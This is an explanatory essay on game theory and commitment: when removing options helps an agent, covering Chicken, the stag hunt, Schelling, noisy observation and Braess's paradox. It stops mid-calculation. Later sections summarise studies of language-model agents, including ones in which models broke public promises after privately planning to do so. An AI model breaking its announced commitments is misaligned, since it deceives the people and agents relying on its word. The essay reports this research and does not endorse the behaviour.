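# When AI agents do better with fewer options

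## When an extra option cannot hurt, and what can break the rule

In decision theory and economics, an agent's *option set* is everything it can do at a given point. The textbook view is that a larger option set is never worse, since an agent that dislikes an extra option can ignore it. This rule is called *monotonicity*. Yet in many situations an agent does better after losing an option, even though it could have ignored that option. A driver in a game of chicken may win by throwing away the steering wheel, a dieter may prefer a restaurant that serves no burgers, and a language model may do a job better when its prompt lists fewer tools (functions the model can call, such as a file search).

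Yudkowsky's essay *Harmful Options* (2008) poses the puzzle informally. If someone choosing X is offered Y and knows that Y is worse, they can keep choosing X, so a rational agent should never do worse for having more options. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had disputed the same reasoning in 1982. The university course notes *Dworkin on Choice* summarize that reasoning as the claim that nobody has to take an extra option, so an unwanted one can do no harm and a wanted one does good. Both versions of the argument hold under the right conditions.

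### The proof

Give each option a a value u(a), a number that is higher the better the option is for the agent. Let A and B be two option sets such that every member of A also belongs to B. Then:

max of u over A ≤ max of u over B

The best option in A is also in B, so the best option in B is at least as good.

Dean's lecture slides *Preference for Commitment* (2017) use restaurant menus to show when an extra option cannot hurt. Suppose that salad is worth 4 to a diner, fish 2 and a burger 1. A restaurant that serves only fish gives the diner 2. If it adds burgers, the diner still orders fish and gets 2. If it adds salad, the diner switches and gets 4. The diner orders an added item only if it is better than what was already on the menu, so removing an option never improves the diner's result. Such a diner would pay nothing to have an item taken off the menu.

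Uncertainty strengthens the case for keeping options. In another of Dean's examples, someone must decide months ahead which drinks to have available on a day that is equally likely to be windy or sunny. Cocoa is worth 3 on a windy day and 1 on a sunny one, while lemonade is worth 1 on a windy day and 2 on a sunny one. Cocoa alone gives 2 on average and lemonade alone gives 1.5, but a person who keeps both and chooses after seeing the weather gets 2.5. Removing lemonade in advance therefore lowers the average by 0.5, even though cocoa is the better drink on average. Anyone who proposes to remove an option has to weigh the expected gain against this kind of loss. Elster (2000) begins *Ulysses Revisited*, a study of why people bind themselves, by granting that in most of everyday life people are right to want more money and more possible occupations, so the cases where less is more are exceptions.

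### Four assumptions

Much of what this proof assumes is implicit in its notation. Writing the value of an option as u(a) means that the value depends only on the option. Writing "max" means that the agent ends up with the best option available, without using any resources to choose it. Together, these conditions amount to four assumptions.

One condition is that *other agents do not react to the option set*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates why this matters by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. For the rock, only physical factors such as its mass and the slope matter, but a person will try to get out of the way and may kick back. Similarly, customers haggle with a shop assistant who may grant discounts. If the till accepts only the marked price, the assistant can sell the same goods to the same customers for more.

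The proof also assumes that an outcome's value doesn't depend on what else was available. Yudkowsky describes a computer game in which a corridor that skips every enemy stays in view while the player fights through the level. Even though the player never takes the corridor, its presence makes the victory worth less. Choosing a dessert is a milder example. A diner who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen passes up thirteen, compared with only one on a menu of two, and people tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. It is unclear how often long menus reduce satisfaction, and a commenter on the essay cited research that found no significant effect, but a single real case would be enough to violate the proof's assumption.

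The rule also requires that choosing take no effort and involve no mistakes. Loewenstein, in *Is More Choice Always Better?*, gives the example of seat belts. Car makers let buyers pick the paint, engine and upholstery, but not the mechanism inside the belt. Most buyers could not judge the mechanisms, so they would spend time deciding and might still make a choice they would bitterly regret after an accident. Deliberation takes effort for machines too. Yudkowsky remarks that one line of code would make an invincible chess program if its only legal move were the winning one, whereas an ordinary program has to use computation to tell good moves from bad. Even when deliberation takes no effort, an extra option can do harm if the chooser makes mistakes. Another reader of the essay observed that a blind choice between a lady and a tiger is better than one between a lady and two tigers. The second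 tiger cuts the chance of finding the lady from a half to a third, and the advice to ignore it is useless to someone who cannot tell which door it is behind. Yudkowsky's puzzle therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the chooser knows Y is worse.

Finally, *the choice must be made and judged by the same standard*. Suppose a financial adviser with ten funds to offer recommends the one that pays the adviser a commission. If the firm had never stocked that fund, the client might have ended up with a better one. The adviser has made no mistake, and by the adviser's own standard the extra fund was purely a gain. Temptation can similarly lead a person to plan dinner by one standard in the morning and order by another in the evening.

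These failures break the proof in two places. When other agents react, or when the alternatives affect the outcome, the value of an option is no longer u(a) but depends on the whole set. Removing one option can then make the others worth more, so even a perfect chooser can gain. When choosing uses resources, goes wrong or follows the wrong standard, the values stay the same, but the proof fails at the step from "the best option is available" to "the agent gets it". In these cases a better chooser could have kept the option and done at least as well, so removal is a substitute for good choosing and is more attractive when good choosing is harder to achieve.

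### Payoffs, strategies and equilibrium

Game theory has terms for describing reactions. A game has two or more *players*. Each player ranks the possible outcomes, and a *payoff* is a number that represents an outcome's place in that player's ranking. A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a player will do at every point where they might have to act. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against what the others are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own.

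The stag hunt, which opens the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, illustrates these terms. Two hunters have lost sight of each other. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

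If Column hunts the stag, Row does best to hunt it too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If Column hunts a hare, Row does best to do the same, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The same holds for Column. If neither player randomizes, the game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt hares. Both hunters are worse off in the second, but neither can do better by switching alone.

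Suppose Row can no longer hunt hares, and Column knows it. Column's best response is to hunt the stag, and the only remaining equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 2. Row did not hunt hares in the good equilibrium, but while the option existed, Column had to allow for the chance that Row would take it.

*Commitment* means giving up some of one's own future options in advance. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) points out that in two-player games of this form, a player's Nash equilibrium payoffs have no fixed relation to the number of strategies that player has, so extra strategies may do harm. But extra strategies cannot lower the payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does, or the payoff of a *leader*, a player who commits to a strategy first while the opponent watches and then replies. In both calculations the opponent's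 reply depends only on the strategy the player actually adopts, so an extra strategy does not change the value of the old ones and the one-line proof applies again. In the stag hunt, by contrast, Column has to act on a guess about what Row will do, and that guess depends partly on what Row could do.

### Removing, hiding and pricing

People who want fewer options, for themselves or for others, sometimes restrict options without removing them. Elster lists several techniques of self-restraint: removing options, making them harder or more expensive to choose, delaying access to them, and avoiding finding out that they exist. These techniques are easy to confuse because they can all produce the same behaviour on an ordinary day.

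Armies have prevented retreat both by removing the option and by penalizing it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's telling, Cortez landed in Mexico with a small force and burned his ships, which made retreat impossible. He burned them where the Aztecs could see, because an enemy can respond to the removal of an option only if it knows about it. Most armies cannot remove the option of retreat, so for much of history they executed deserters instead. A soldier under that threat can still run, but running is at least as bad for him as staying. The threat can fail if he is desperate enough to accept the penalty or doesn't believe it will be carried out.

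Hiding an option changes only the *displayed options*, the part of the option set that an agent has in front of it when it chooses. Someone using a search engine may pick the best item on the first page of results without clicking through to a better one on page three. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay conclude that an observer who sees a person pick y while x was available cannot infer that the person prefers y to x, since the person may never have considered x. With language models, the difference between the displayed options and the option set is easy to overlook. Deleting a tool's description from the prompt changes the displayed options, but the option set shrinks only if the software around the model would also refuse the call.

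How a choice is arranged can strongly affect what people pick, even when nobody hides, removes or reprices an option. Loewenstein reports a natural experiment with car insurance in two American states, where drivers could pay less if they accepted a reduced right to sue for pain and suffering. The default was the full right in Pennsylvania and the reduced right in New Jersey. About 75 to 80 percent of drivers in each state kept the default, so most drivers in Pennsylvania had the full right and most in New Jersey did not.

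The kind of agent described in the proof would not behave like this. Mongin and Cozic (2018), in *Rethinking nudge*, separate four things that determine a decision: the physical set of options, financial constraints, beliefs and preferences. They argue that if an intervention changes none of these and the choice still changes, the decision process must not have been fully rational. They also warn that people may have serious reasons for treating two supposedly equivalent descriptions differently. A driver might well read a default as a recommendation, for example, which would be a sensible change in beliefs. In either case, an improvement after a change in display does not prove that the agent was better off *unable* to take the option.

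### Better for whom

So far, "better" has mostly meant better for the agent that loses the option. It can also mean better for everyone involved, or better for the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation that the agent acts for and whose standard is used to judge the outcome. Removing an option can be better in one of these senses and not in another.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this. The police hold two robbers and offer each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years; if both confess, each serves five; if neither does, each serves two. Whatever the other does, confessing means less time in prison, so both confess and serve five years. If only the first prisoner loses the ability to confess, the second still confesses and goes free, while the first serves ten years instead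 of five. If neither can confess, each serves two years instead of five.

Removing one player's option may help the opponent more often than it helps that player. In a simulation of small random games, the post *how often does taking away options help* found that deleting an option helped the player who lost it usually less than a third of the time, and helped the opponent about half the time.

When an agent acts for a principal, the agent's own loss may not matter. If a financial adviser's firm drops a fund that pays commission, the adviser earns less and has reason to object, but the client gets better advice without ever having seen the list of funds.

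## Chicken: giving up the ability to swerve

In the stag hunt, both hunters end up with more when Row loses the ability to hunt hares, but in Chicken, a player who gives up an option gains mostly at the other player's expense. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, they crash. Row's payoff is again listed first.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
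|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Row goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Going straight against a driver who will swerve earns 1 instead of 0, and swerving against a driver who will go straight earns −1 instead of −10, so each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. If neither driver randomizes, the game therefore has two Nash equilibria, each with one driver going straight and the other swerving. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain 1 by going straight.

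In a third equilibrium both drivers randomize. If Column goes straight with probability p, Row's expected payoffs are:

swerve: −p

straight: (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p

Row is willing to randomize only if swerving and going straight have the same expected payoff, which happens at p = 0.1. The same calculation applies to Column. When each driver goes straight with probability 0.1, both swerve 81 percent of the time, exactly one swerves 18 percent of the time, and they crash 1 percent of the time. Each driver's expected payoff is −0.1.

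Now suppose Row pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out the window while Column watches. Row can no longer swerve, so the top line of the table disappears. Column can swerve for −1 or go straight for −10, so Column swerves and Row gets 1.

How much Row gains depends on what would have happened otherwise. Row gains 1.1 compared with the randomizing equilibrium, 2 compared with the equilibrium in which Row swerves, and nothing if Column was going to swerve anyway. In the first case, Column's payoff drops from −0.1 to −1. The two payoffs add up to zero whenever at least one driver swerves, so the pair's combined gain in that case is only 0.2, which comes from removing the 1 percent risk of a crash.

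Row could have gone straight with the wheel still in place. Losing the wheel helps Row because it changes Column's reply, but the benefit depends on which option Row loses. If a safety device made it impossible for Row to go straight, Column would go straight and Row would get −1.

### Schelling's argument

The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls first having the general idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* but not the book itself. He then spent five years on foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea in practice, and wrote it up at Yale in the 1950s. The essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960.

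The essay starts from a puzzle about bargaining. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 200 for something, its owner would accept as little as 100, and both know this. Any price in between is better for both than no sale. But at any of those prices, at least one of them would have accepted something worse, and the other knows it, so reasoning about what each would accept can't pick out a price. If the buyer becomes unable to pay more than 110 and can prove it, that settles the price, because the owner must now choose between 110 and nothing. Schelling wrote that in a contest like this, "freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

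The tactic depends on a mixture of conflict and shared interest. In the preface to a later edition of the book, Schelling (1980) describes a senior scholar who had known that conflict and shared interest could coexist but had thought they were separable. They are inseparable in Chicken, because Row wins the contest over who swerves only if Column also wants to avoid a crash. If Column minded losing face more than crashing, throwing away the wheel would get both drivers killed.

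### Seen, irreversible and in time

Row gains only if Column knows that the wheel is gone. Suppose Row disables it in secret while Column goes on playing the randomizing equilibrium. Row now always goes straight and has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, the same as before. If Column was instead going straight because it expected Row to swerve, Row's payoff falls from −1 to −10. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but delays announcing it, and the Americans learn of it only after their bombers are on the way.

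The loss must also be one that Row can't undo. If Row has a spare steering wheel under the seat, Column can go straight, and Row, who prefers −1 to −10, will fit the spare and swerve. Column doesn't need to be certain that Row can't swerve to be deterred, though. Let r be the probability that Row can't, and suppose that Row will swerve if able to. Going straight then gives Column (1 − r) − 10r = 1 − 11r, against −1 for swerving, so Column swerves if r is above 2/11, or about 18 percent. When a crash is this bad, even a doubtful commitment can work, which is also a reason for Column to be wary of bluffs.

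A penalty for swerving has the same effect as removing the steering wheel only if it is greater than 9. When Column goes straight, Row loses 9 more by crashing than by swerving, so if Row stood to lose only 5 on a bet against swerving, it would still swerve.

Finally, Row must throw away the wheel before Column does. If Column's wheel is already gone, Row's best reply is to swerve and get −1, which Row can do only with a wheel. If both drivers throw their wheels away at the same moment, each expecting to win, neither can swerve, so both get −10.

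The danger is built into the tactic whenever both sides can use it. Suppose that the drivers decide simultaneously whether to throw away their wheels, and that if neither does, they play the randomizing equilibrium for −0.1 each. Deciding whether to throw is now a game of Chicken in its own right. If each throws with probability t, the two choices are equally good when:

1 − 11t = −t − 0.1(1 − t)

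The left side is the payoff from throwing the wheel, and the right side is the payoff from keeping it. The solution is t ≈ 0.109. Each driver's expected payoff then falls from −0.1 to about −0.2, and the chance of a crash rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. The ability to remove one's own options is itself an extra option, and in this equilibrium both drivers would be better off if neither had it.

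### When the other side sees imperfectly

Row can throw the wheel away in plain view or disable it in secret. In an intermediate case, Column sees what Row did but occasionally misreads it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that in such cases even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a game where the first mover must resist a temptation. A supplier makes either good or cheap products, and a shop then places a large or small order. The supplier's payoff comes first.

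| | Large order | Small order |
|---|---|---|
| **Good products** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Cheap products** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two choose at the same time, the supplier makes cheap products, because they earn it more whatever the shop orders. The shop expects this and orders little, so the supplier gets a payoff of 1. If the shop can inspect the products before ordering, the supplier makes good ones, wins the large order and gets 3.

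Now suppose the inspection is wrong once in a hundred times and the supplier is certain to make good products. A shop that knows this will attribute any bad report to error and place the large order anyway. But if the shop ignores bad reports, the supplier can switch to cheap products and get 4. So the supplier can't be certain to make good products in any equilibrium. If neither side randomizes, the only equilibrium is cheap products and a small order, and the supplier gets 1 again.

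In reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that the conclusion depends on ruling out randomization. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome the first mover could get under perfect observation. In the supplier's game, suppose the supplier makes good products 99 percent of the time. A bad report is then equally likely to come from a faulty inspection or from cheap products, so the shop does equally well with a large or a small order after receiving one. If it responds to a bad report with a small order about 34 percent of the time, the supplier has no reason to change its strategy and gets about 2.99, almost the full 3. The shop has a reason to act on the reports because the supplier occasionally makes cheap products.

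The equilibrium in which the supplier gets 1 still exists, so the theory doesn't settle which equilibrium people would reach. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, a laboratory study, tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's with signals of different quality and found no support for his result among experienced players. In a more recent theoretical paper, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the second mover pay for a more precise view of the first mover's action and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

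Noise has a different effect in Chicken. The outcome Row wants, in which Row goes straight and Column swerves, is an equilibrium even when nobody observes anything, so noise can't eliminate it. But noise makes the opposite outcome an equilibrium again. If Column is convinced that Row will swerve, Column can dismiss seeing Row throw out the steering wheel as an observation error and go straight. A Row who expects this does better to keep the wheel and swerve. Row could be sure of getting 1 with perfect observation, but with slight noise Row may get less, depending on what Column expects.

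### Language models in games of Chicken

The drivers so far have worked out their best replies. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests what language models do in 1,535 scenarios, 379 of which are games of Chicken. To create the scenarios, the language model GPT-5.1 searched the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks, for those that involve several parties with their own interests. It then wrote a story for each suitable game and filtered out weak stories. Each story describes a decision from one party's point of view and gives the stakes in words, without numbers. The model under test recommends an action for each party separately, and the two recommendations together determine the outcome.

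Their main score is the share of scenarios in which the two choices give the highest total payoff. In Chicken, the fifteen models averaged 0.77. Nine of them scored between 0.87 and 0.92, with Claude 4.5 Opus the highest, but Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.54 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.36. The score measures swerving imperfectly because in a third of the Chicken scenarios, as in the drivers' table above, the total is the same whether one party gives way or both do. The share of scenarios in which both parties gave way ranged from 0.27 for Qwen3 8B to 0.97 for Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2.

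Most of these models usually reach an outcome that is not an equilibrium. They avoid crashes, but an opponent could easily exploit them, even without giving up the ability to swerve. With the drivers' payoffs, going straight against someone who swerves 97 percent of the time is worth 0.67 on average, while swerving is worth −0.03. The caution does not seem to come only from the alarming stories. When Cobben and colleagues showed fourteen of the models only a table of payoffs, the average score rose by 0.02 in Chicken but fell by 0.47 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

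The researchers also tried to improve the outcomes for six of the models by adding a paragraph to the prompt. In one version, which describes a commitment device, *the other party* has signed a binding contract to take the action that is best for both, with independent monitoring and heavy penalties. In Chicken, that action is normally to give way. In another version, the other party only sends a message announcing the same intention. Across all six types of game, the contracts raised the average score by 0.03, the smallest gain of the five interventions, but in Chicken, crashes rose from 6 percent of games to 38 percent with the contracts and 26 percent with the messages.

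This follows from the drivers' table, where the best reply to someone who is certain to swerve is to go straight. Because each side read that the other was bound to give way, many of the models went straight, which caused a crash when both sides did it. Neither side was actually bound, because the contract existed only in the text that the opponent read. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models respond to what they believe an opponent can't do, but it doesn't test Schelling's tactic, which requires one side to lose the ability to swerve and the other to know it.

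### Announcing a choice and removing the alternative

A driver could also keep the steering wheel and announce, "I am going straight." If Column believes this and swerves, the driver does best by going straight. But Column can make the same announcement, and if Column then goes straight, the first driver will prefer swerving to crashing. Game theorists call this kind of message, which doesn't change anyone's payoffs or options, *cheap talk*.

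How far a language model's promises can be trusted is partly an empirical question. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a public promise and then let them choose in private. Chicken was not among the six games, but the Volunteer's Dilemma is similar. A player gets 0 for volunteering and 1 for leaving it to someone else who volunteers, and everyone gets −5 if nobody does. Across all the games, the models broke the promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios on average, from about 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke it 72.9 percent of the time when they could gain without hurting the others, and 38.4 percent of the time when their gain would harm the group.

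These figures probably overstate how often a model would break a promise it made itself. The researchers assigned the promises so that every model would face the same situations, and they instructed each model to maximize its payout. When most models broke a promise, their reasoning seldom mentioned the promise.

A companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds, and in each round every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Claude-Opus-4.6 never broke its word in a game where the group's reward depends on the member who works least, but did so 61.9 percent of the time in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama-4-Maverick broke its word 98.6 percent of the time in a game about whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when fewer than half the group go. In the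 conditions where agents broke their word most often, more than 90 percent of the breaches were already in the private plan.

An agent may break its announcement without trying to cheat. In a game where diners split the bill equally, groups of Llama agents repeatedly announced that they would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off. Problems arose in mixed groups, where Llama tended to act on what others announced, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated announcements as non-binding. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The gap appeared in the first round and did not close over the ten rounds.

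Communication can still reduce conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of models choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. The outcomes were ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the game ended at the first attack. When the models could exchange non-binding messages, the share of games that ended in conflict fell from 65 to 42.5 percent. These players had a reason to stay peaceful, since a peaceful round led to another and they did not know how many rounds remained. In the single-shot Chicken scenarios, a reassuring message had the opposite effect, because a player who believes the other will yield has an immediate reason to press on.

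### Commitments that bind only if everyone agrees

A driver can throw away the steering wheel without the other driver's agreement, so both can do it at once and crash. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies a safer arrangement for agents that learn by trial and error. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and then accepts or rejects the joint plan. The environment carries out the plan if every agent accepts it; otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely.

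The main experiments do not include Chicken, but the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma show how the arrangement works. In the story of the two robbers, cooperating means staying silent and defecting means confessing. Agents that learned independently, with no way to commit, soon settled on defecting. Agents given the new arrangement and a learning method designed for it learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation almost every time. In rounds without an agreement, their probability of cooperating fell to zero, so they had not become more cooperative in general. They also learned to reject plans under which they would cooperate while the other agent defected.

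The method also worked in a game where no single-round deal could benefit both sides. If only one agent gives way, it gets −1 and the other gets 2. Every other outcome gives both 0, so neither will agree to give way just once. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to plans several steps long, the agents learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per step.

The arrangement would let both drivers commit to swerving. Each would get 0 instead of −0.1, and neither could be locked on a collision course, because a plan binds no one unless both drivers accept it. A driver who expects to throw away the wheel first, and so get 1, would still have reason to refuse.

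Nobody in this arrangement has to trust anyone's word. A language-model agent could offer the same assurance only if the software around it blocked the action the model had promised not to take.

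## How often removing an option helps in games

A driver in Chicken does better without the option to swerve but does badly without the option to go straight. In some games, removing an option never helps. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and Row wins a point from Column if the sides match and loses one if they don't.

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
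|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time and gets 0 on average. If Row visibly gives up tails, Column shows tails every time and Row gets −1. Giving up heads is just as bad. Either commitment is as visible and irreversible as throwing away a steering wheel, but it hurts Row because Row needs to be unpredictable.

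### Committing to a mixture

Row could instead commit to tossing a fair coin and showing whatever comes up. Column would know the odds but not the result, and Row would get 0, the same as without any commitment. This holds more generally. According to von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, a leader in a two-player game who can commit to any mixed strategy, meaning any set of probabilities over its actions, has equilibrium payoffs at least as high as in the simultaneous game. (If the payoffs contain ties, the leader may have a range of equilibrium payoffs, and the theorem compares the ranges.)

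When a game has no tied payoffs, a leader that commits to a strategy first can get at least as much as it gets in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If it commits to its equilibrium strategy, the follower's old reply is still a best reply. If another reply is equally good for the follower, the leader can shift its probabilities slightly to make the follower prefer the reply the leader wants, giving up as little of its own payoff as it likes. Some other mixture may earn the leader more.

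The supplier who sells to a shop gets 1 without commitment and 3 by committing to good products. It does even better by committing to exactly half good products, because the shop is willing to place a large order as long as at least half are good. The supplier then gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5, while the shop gets only 0.5, less than the 1 it gets without commitment.

A result in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* explains why the supplier's best commitment is a mixture while the driver's is a single action. In games without ties, if the leader's best commitment is a single action, that action and the follower's reply were already an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Throwing away the wheel in Chicken therefore gets Row the best equilibrium the game already had. When commitment can give the leader more than any equilibrium would, the leader has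 to randomize to gain the most. Randomizing is harder to arrange than removing an option, because both actions stay possible and the follower has to believe the leader's stated odds.

The leader can gain without making the follower worse off. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for identical lost luggage, each naming a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 more and the higher claimant 2 less. Each wants to undercut the other by 1, so in the only equilibrium both claim 2. If one traveller gives up every claim but 100, the other claims 99 and gets 101, and the first gets 97. The same paper found that with the best mixed commitment, the two travellers' payoffs are equal and very close to the best they could achieve together.

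All this is for two players. With three or more, von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold.

### Giving up some actions and keeping several

Most real commitments leave some choice open. A firm that builds a large factory has ruled out being a small producer but can still decide how much to make. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studied two-stage games in which each player first restricts itself to some of its strategies, and then the players play the game that remains.

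Removing an option doesn't help in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because a prisoner who gives up the option to confess only serves a longer sentence, as Zhu and colleagues also point out. But Renou showed that when the dilemma is repeated a fixed number of times, such commitments can lead to an efficient outcome, in which nobody can do better without making someone else worse off.

A two-round version shows how this can work. Suppose the police offer the robbers the same deal twice and the sentences add up. Normally both confess both times and serve ten years. Now suppose each robber publicly discards every plan except two:

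- stay silent the first time, then copy what the other did;
- confess both times.

If both follow the first plan, each serves 2 + 2 = 4 years. A robber who switched to the second plan would serve 0 + 5 = 5 years, so neither switches. A robber who stayed silent and then confessed would have served only 2 years, but neither can do that any more.

Each robber also needs to keep the harsher plan. If one kept only the copying plan, the other could refuse to commit, stay silent once and then confess, and the first would serve 2 + 10 = 12 years. A robber who has kept the harsher plan can confess both times against a partner who refuses to commit, so the partner gains nothing by refusing.

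Renou's players can choose which strategies to give up. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, asked what happens when a leader must choose from a fixed list of restrictions. In their main example two firms make the same product, and each chooses how much. A firm that makes x while its rival makes y earns:

x − xy − 0.6x²

If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. If the leader can commit to any quantity, it produces 1, the follower does best by producing nothing, and the leader earns 0.4.

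Suppose the leader can commit only to making less than 3/2 or to making at least 3/2. If it commits to the upper range, it makes 3/2, the least that range allows. The follower again makes nothing, and the leader earns 0.15. This is well below 0.4 but above 0.124, so even a crude restriction helps. Bizzotto and colleagues proved that when the list divides the leader's actions into separate, unbroken ranges, the leader never earns less than its lowest payoff from simultaneous play.

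The guarantee fails if one of the ranges has a hole in it. Suppose the leader must choose between a middle range, from just above 1/8 up to 1/3, and everything outside it. In the middle range, the leader makes 1/3 and earns 0.081. The other choice includes 5/11, which might earn the leader 0.124. But suppose the follower expects the leader to make only 1/8, and so makes 0.73. The leader's best reply would be about 0.23, which is in the hole. Of the quantities it can still choose, 1/8 earns 0.0245 and anything just above 1/3 earns about 0.0236. So the leader makes 1/8, as the follower expected. A leader who fears this settles for the middle range and earns about a third less than it would with no restrictions.

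That outcome is not inevitable. In another equilibrium, the leader takes the range with the hole and both firms make 5/11. The leader would also be safe if the list included the option of giving up nothing. The danger is having to choose among badly shaped restrictions, which could easily happen when others draw up the list.

Restricting an opponent can also backfire. *When does restricting your opponent's freedom hurt you?* (Pei, 2016) gives an example in which a player who can remove only a limited number of the opponent's actions does better to remove none. A player who can restrict the opponent to any single action can always do so without doing worse. In any equilibrium the opponent plays some mixture of actions, and the player's best reply to a mixture never earns more than the best reply to the most favourable action in it.

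### Random games

Theorists choose their examples to make a point, so the examples are a poor guide to how often removing an option helps. The post *how often does taking away options help* tried to measure this with random games. It filled payoff tables with random numbers between 0 and 1, found the Nash equilibria of each game, and averaged each player's payoff over them, weighting each equilibrium equally. It then deleted one of the first player's options, found the equilibria again, and counted an improvement whenever a player's average rose.

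The author found that removing an option helped the player who lost it, in most cases, less than a third of the time, and helped the other player about half the time. The player who lost the option gained most often when both players had many options, such as six each, and usually didn't gain when it had many and the other player had few.

These games gave each player at least three options, which leaves out two-option games such as Chicken. For two options each, the odds can be calculated exactly if every payoff is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With the same averaging, the player who loses an option gains about 12 percent of the time, and the other player gains about 37 percent of the time.

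Most of that 12 percent comes from the one in eight random two-by-two games that have two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, as Chicken and the stag hunt do. Deleting one of a player's options at random raises that player's average payoff about 62 percent of the time in those games and about 5 percent of the time in all others. Chicken is therefore a good example of the games in which removal tends to help, but not of two-by-two games in general.

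Even so, these percentages don't carry over to real situations. One commenter on the post objected that the result depends heavily on which games people face. In a game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, such as matching pennies, losing an option never helps the player who loses it, because its equilibrium payoff is the most it can guarantee itself, and that can't rise when it has fewer strategies. A sample of such games would have given 0 percent. Real payoffs also follow patterns that independent random numbers lack. For example, two drivers heading towards each other both want to avoid a crash, even if they disagree about other things.

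The results also depend on averaging across equilibria. In the stag hunt, deleting the hare option raises a hunter's average payoff from 4/3 to 2 because the average before deletion includes the equilibrium in which both hunt hares and the one in which both randomize. Hunters who were already catching stags together would gain nothing. But the simulation deletes options without regard to what they do, whereas someone who gives up an option on purpose can pick the one whose loss helps most, so the figures are best read as a base rate for blind removal. They show that a player can gain from losing an option even in a game that wasn't designed for it, and that the removal more often benefits another player.

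### A road that slows everyone down

The simulation takes an option from one player at a time. When many players share an option, removing it for everyone can help them all. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known case in 1968. The version here uses the road network in Rathour (2021), *Braess's Paradox*, slides based on a textbook chapter by Easley and Kleinberg (2012), *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory*.

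Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by one of two routes. The northern route begins with a narrow road, which takes x/100 minutes when x cars use it, and ends with a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. In equilibrium 2,000 drivers take each route, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the authorities build a link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, and crossing it takes no time. A narrow road takes 40 minutes even with all 4,000 cars on it, which is less than the 45 minutes on a wide road. Every driver therefore does best to take the first narrow road, the link and the second narrow road. The trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes would need 85.

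Closing the link saves every driver 15 minutes, even though each was already free to ignore it. A driver who ignores it alone barely reduces the traffic and has a trip 5 minutes longer. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, removing the option helps a player only if the others lose it too.

It doesn't have to go for all of them, however. Suppose the authorities ban k drivers from the link and these drivers split evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road then carries 4,000 − k/2 cars, so the trip takes:

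banned drivers: 85 − k/200 minutes

everyone else: 80 − k/100 minutes

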